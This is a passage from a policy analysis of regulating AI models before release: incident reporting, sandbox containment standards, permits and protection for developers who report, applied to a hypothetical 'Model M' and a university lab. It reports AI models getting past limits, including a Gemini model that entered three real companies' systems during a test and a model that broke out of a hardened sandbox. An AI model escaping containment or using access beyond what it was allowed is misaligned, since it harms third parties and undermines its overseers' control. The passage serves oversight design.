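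Reporting requirements also need enforcement. Kwon and Casper list fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing models until the company shows that its internal use complies. The ban would give a regulator leverage over M's developer, which wants to sell M in September, but not over a company that never intends to sell its model.

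### Incident reports at every stage

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). American states have since followed. An event triggers the duty to report, so in principle the duty can apply equally to finished and unfinished models. In practice, the laws' definitions limit when it applies. Bastians and Herbosch doubt that the EU's rule will cover future escapes by unreleased models, and the state laws mostly require injury or enormous damage before an incident must be reported.

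A case that Google disclosed on 18 September shows the difficulty. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model found information online, guessed credentials and got into the systems of three real companies. Soares reports that the model believed these systems were within the scope of the test. If so, it did not deceive Google. The only category in the state laws that does not require actual harm requires deception, so Google would probably not have to report the intrusions to those states.

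Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report an incident on how much the government or the public could learn from it. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. They argue that the law can require brief reports for a wide range of events and keep its narrower categories for more burdensome disclosures.

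They also want detailed reports. After an escape, officials would need to know how strong the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the model had, how long the company took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Since nobody can list every relevant question in advance, regulators would need powers to investigate. They should also be able to warn other companies that use the same vulnerable software.

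In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group recommend incident reporting and learning from near misses, which are events that almost caused harm. Near misses are valuable because they are far more common than disasters, but their number also makes them hard to handle. If M's staff generate a million outputs a day and the model works around a restriction in 0.01% of them, that is 100 possible reports a day. A monthly count with a few detailed examples would be more useful than 3,000 separate forms.

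A developer can evade the duty to report by monitoring its tests poorly or by describing every escape as a configuration mistake. Victims and outside researchers provide some check, as they did in the German wiki case, but only after an agent has reached somebody else's computer. Reporting takes testers little work as long as the first notice is short. The university lab would owe a report only if its experiment affected somebody outside, and requiring one in that case would be reasonable.

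### Containment standards and permits

A containment rule would apply only to tests that combine a capable model, tools it could use to reach other computers, and reduced safeguards. Pandit suggests a similar measure, in which regulators might restrict internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems, but it would apply after an incident. A standard would impose such conditions before any incident, and a permit would also require a regulator to approve the arrangements before the test.

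Kwon and Casper describe the protections that a valuable internal model needs, including computers isolated from the internet, limits on who can use the model, hardware that makes the weights difficult to copy, monitoring for malicious insiders, and checks on suppliers. These measures are expensive, and a company that skips them can reach its next model sooner. Competition therefore discourages good containment even among developers who want it, which is a strong argument for making containment compulsory.

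A standard for testing unfinished systems should assume that the sandbox may fail. GPT-6.2 Astra got through a hardened test network with no planted weakness, so software barriers alone are unlikely to be enough. An alarm is not enough either, since OpenAI's staff let their evaluation continue after one went off. The standard should therefore specify which alarms stop a test automatically and who may restart it.

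An inspector can check much of this without judging whether M is safe or seeing its weights. They can look for network connections, set off an alarm to see whether the test stops, and hire experts to attack the sandbox. This makes containment much easier to verify than safety. The main way developers could avoid the rule would be to call a dangerous test something else. A model practising hacking tasks during reinforcement learning can escape just as it can during an evaluation, so the rule should cover both.

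Permits would add a second review, but they could cause long delays. M's developer plans 40 tests with safeguards off in the 78 days before general release. If it designed each test in light of the last result and waited 30 days for each permit, it would spend 1,200 days waiting, more than three years. One permit for all cyber tests on an isolated network would take 30 days, and the developer could apply for it on 16 May. A standard without a permit would involve no wait, so it seems the better choice for routine tests. Regulators could reserve permits for tests that need an internet connection.

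Testers can copy parts of the internet into the sandbox to keep isolated tests realistic, but this takes work and never captures everything. Small evaluators might not be able to afford an isolated network, so governments or developers may have to lend them one.

Such a rule would not cover the students' small model, because it can't attack anything. But suppose the same students download a powerful open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), train it to stop refusing requests, give it a list of targets, and run it on a computer connected to the internet. They should have to contain it, even though they are at a university and their purpose is scientific.

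### Protection for developers who report

Developers may hide a bad result if reporting it exposes them to punishment. One answer is to protect those who look for problems and report them promptly. As act legal notes, the Commission has given an assurance that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This helps a little, but it offers no immunity from investigation or fines.

A stronger rule could reduce or waive the regulator's fines if the developer had followed a containment standard, reported within days and handed over its logs. It should not affect victims' claims, for the same reasons that apply to outside testers. Developers could abuse the rule by sending the regulator vague reports about everything and claiming protection later, so it should cover only what they have disclosed in detail. It would also need to exclude recklessness, or a company could rely on prompt reporting instead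 of building an adequate sandbox.

This kind of protection encourages disclosure but does not require it. A developer that expects nobody to discover an incident may still keep quiet, because it expects to pay no fine that way, not even a reduced one. The protection therefore works best alongside a duty to report and some chance that an outsider will read the logs.

### The designs applied to Model M and the university lab

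| Design | When it first affects M | Effect on the university lab |
|---|---|---|
| Market trigger with guidance | 1 June, 15 July or 1 September, depending on the guidance | None before publication, and some helpful certainty |
| Functional triggers alone | 1 June or soon after | Possible duties for a harmless model |
| Training compute of 10^25 operations | 6 February | None |
| Limit of 10^22 operations for running the model | 2 June with 500 engineers, 17 December with five | None |
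| Quarterly reports above a capability level | 30 June | None if the law presumes small models fall below the level, otherwise tests to prove it |
| Incident reports | The day the developer learns of an incident | A short report if outsiders are affected |
| Containment standard | 15 June, or earlier if training includes hacking tasks | None, unless the lab tests a capable model from elsewhere |
| Protection for those who report | When the developer reports | Helpful if an experiment goes wrong |

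Only two of these designs could burden the lab much: functional triggers without a minimum size, and capability reports without a presumption for small models. A compute threshold would fix both with little loss of safety, provided that it does not also exempt a lab from containment requirements when it works with somebody else's powerful model. For such a lab, the law should count the computation used to train the original model, because the students' own training run may be tiny.
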